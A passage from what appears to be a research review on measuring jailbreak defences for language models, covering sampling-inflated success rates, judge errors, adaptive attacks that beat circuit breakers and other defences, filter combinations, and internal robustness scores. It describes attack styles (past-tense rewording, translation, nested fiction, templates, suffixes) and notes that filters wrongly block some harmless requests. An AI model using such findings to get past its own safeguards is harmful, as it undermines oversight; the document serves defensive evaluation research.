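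Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal should do better on later attempts, and the formula doesn't account for this. It can therefore overestimate or underestimate the attacker's success, so researchers need to measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of extrapolating from one.

Llama-2-7B-Chat may refuse a request once and comply when asked again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested the model with 50 unaltered AdvBench requests. None succeeded when the model gave one answer per request. When it gave 100 answers per request, at an ordinary level of randomness, the success rate was 100% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 80% when judged by a trained classifier, and 50% when judged by a language model applying the StrongREJECT rubric. One of the researchers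 checked informally and put the rate at about 42%.

The spread between judges has a similar cause to the rise in success. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 safe answers. A judge that is accurate enough for single answers may therefore be useless for deciding whether any of 100 attempts succeeded.

### Circuit breakers under adaptive attack

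Nasr's team tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against circuit breakers, they succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge are unlikely to explain these rates.

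The same defence had stopped GCG completely on Llama 3 in Xie and colleagues' tests. A developer who saw only that result would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The 100% attack success rate is also evidence against the idea that circuit breakers should work against any jailbreak.

The result leaves open whether mechanism-guided hardening works. Circuit breakers don't rely on a located circuit, so a repair aimed at the right components might do better. The result also doesn't show that behavioural training is better, because the 12 defences included none of the methods that optimise jailbreaks during training, such as R2D2. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, used benchmarks that varied between defences, and warn against ranking the defences by their scores.

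ReFAT, ASGuard and attention suppression were not among the 12. Their own published tests leave the question of adaptive attacks largely open:

- ReFAT faced general-purpose prompt attacks and removal of the refusal direction. Recalculating that direction during training resembles training inside the loop, but ReFAT doesn't search for the worst disturbance. An adaptive test would look for prompts that defeat refusal by some other route.
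- ASGuard faced past-tense rewordings and two other existing attacks. The past-tense circuit changed after the repair, so an attacker who targeted the new circuit would be a better test than more rewordings.
- Ben-Tov and colleagues tested attention suppression only on suffixes made without it. The adaptive version would make new suffixes with the suppression switched on.

DeepRefusal has had at least one small test of this kind. Recalculating the refusal direction on the repaired Llama 2 exposed a weakness that had not shown up with the original direction. The test required a new measurement but no new attack method, and any repair that protects a direction should undergo at least this much testing.

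### A fair comparison

To find out whether interpretability improves a defence, researchers would need to train several versions of one model on the same harmful and harmless requests.

| Version | What comparing it with the targeted repair would show |
|---|---|
| The same repair applied to random components | Whether the location matters |
| Plain refusal training | Whether the repair adds anything to the extra refusals |
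| Behavioural adversarial training, with attacks updated in the loop | Whether knowing the mechanism beats training on attacks |

The random components should match the chosen ones in number and layer, and changing them should disturb the activations by about as much. Each version should also get equal tuning. Equal compute is harder to arrange, because R2D2 needs far more computation per step than ReFAT. Reporting results at several amounts of compute would be more informative than choosing one, and the total should include the compute used to find the location.

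A separate team should then attack every version with full knowledge of its defence, and the comparison should use the best attack found against each. Testing all versions on the same fixed prompts would be a poor test, because those prompts might happen to be easier for one defence to block. The attackers should include people as well as several kinds of automated search, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal skill.

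The budget given to each attack can decide which one wins. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared a nested-fiction attack with a rewriting attack. When the fiction attack had one answer per request and rewriting ran five searches, rewriting won by 64% to 32%. When the fiction attack had five answers and rewriting ran one search, fiction won by 66% to 16%. The second comparison was fairer in the number of answers but not in the amount of computation, because rewriting also uses the model to revise its prompts.

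A fair comparison gives plain requests, with no jailbreak added, as many attempts as the attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG. The study counted its own method as successful if any of 392 answers succeeded, while GCG got only one answer. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers would be 98%. They also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 plain requests 50 times each, with its sampling set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on the same requests, though with a different judge. Many of the requests were not really harmful, which inflates both figures.

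The judge needs checking on every version. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Take two models that both fail half the time. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on one model reports 60%. With 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, it reports 46%. Its accuracy is 80% in both cases, and the 14-point gap between the models does not exist. A defence that makes a model write gibberish could easily change a judge's errors in this way. Luo and Han found that HarmBench's judge agreed with people on 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% from defended ones, although they had deliberately included doubtful cases among the former.

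Using several judges helps expose such problems. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by checking for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time when judged by the StrongREJECT rubric. Of 50 Vicuna answers reviewed, 31 merely translated the request back into English. *JailMeter* (2026) would exclude these, because it counts a success only if the answer addresses the harmful request completely. Human labels are still needed when judges agree, because judges can make the same mistake.

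Researchers should account for over-refusal before ranking the versions. They could adjust each version until it refuses, say, 5% of harmless requests, and then compare attack success rates. They should also repeat the experiment on several pretraining runs, because the same attack can vary in strength between runs. With 100 requests per version, the difference between 10% and 15% success is only five requests, about one standard error of the difference.

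### Combined defences under equal budgets

*CASCADE* supplies part of this design. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, and gave every attack in a category the same number of queries. In a category with 15 queries, a method with five suffixes could use each one three times, and a method with one template could use it 15 times. With query counts matched, role-play prompts did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

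Some defences filtered the prompt or the answer, and others changed the prompt. No single defence was best against every attack, and combinations usually did better. The table shows the share of 100 requests on which each of two attacks succeeded. One attack has a language model rewrite the request, and the other hides the request in a fixed template.

| Defence | Rewriting, Vicuna | Rewriting, GPT-3.5 | Template, Vicuna | Template, GPT-3.5 |
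|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Two prompt filters | 48% | 50% | 19% | 21% |
| Two answer filters | 11% | 9% | 56% | 55% |
| All four | 4% | 4% | 20% | 16% |

The two stages work together about as well as independent filters would against rewriting. If the stages also failed independently against the template, about 11% of those attacks would get past both, but the answer filters add almost nothing on Vicuna. Template attacks that get past one stage tend to get past the other, so a developer cannot estimate the combined failure rate of separate layers by multiplying their individual failure rates.

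Across five attacks, the four filters reduced attack success by an average of 94.6%, while usefulness fell by 7.8%. They remained effective on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but blocked 7 to 8% of XSTest's harmless requests, none of which the models rejected without the filters.

These results come from fixed attacks. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Nasr's team combined several detectors and still got past them. *CASCADE* also left out defences that change a model's weights or activations, so it doesn't show whether an internal repair would catch the cases that get past every filter.

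### Internal measures of robustness

Attack success is zero for a model that is nowhere near complying, and also for one that only just refuses. An internal measure might distinguish them before an attack succeeds. Yu and colleagues use a safety score that compares the model's probabilities for a refusal and a compliant answer while its activations are under attack. Written as a difference, it is

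z = log p(refusal) − log p(compliant answer).

The paper prints one logarithm divided by the other, which would make the score fall as refusal became more likely. If the probabilities of refusing and complying are 0.90 and 0.01, z is 4.5. If they are 0.50 and 0.40, z is 0.2. A model that always chose the more likely answer would refuse in both cases, but with random sampling it would soon comply in the second.

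Researchers could also measure how far an attack lowers the refusal signal, the smallest disturbance of the activations that breaks refusal, or a suffix's dominance score. These measures change gradually, so they can show progress even when every attack fails, and they may indicate which attack has come closest. They may be informative, since Chang and colleagues' refusal signal partly predicted which of two models a prompt would break more often.

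That relationship may not hold once a model is trained on the measure. A developer who rewards a large refusal signal might get a model that produces the signal without relying on it to refuse. Attention suppression would almost automatically lower a suffix's dominance score, even if the attack still worked. A similar problem has already occurred in models trained with INSEP and circuit breakers. The usual way of calculating the refusal direction missed information about harm in one case and a remaining weakness in the other, and a different measurement found both.

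A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some measures out of the training loss and recalculating them after training with a different method. The measures also need testing. Researchers could train many models in different ways, record each measure, and see whether it predicts how much effort an adaptive attacker needs per success. The 150 small models that Chang and colleagues trained would be a practical place to start, because they differ in known ways and take little compute to attack repeatedly.
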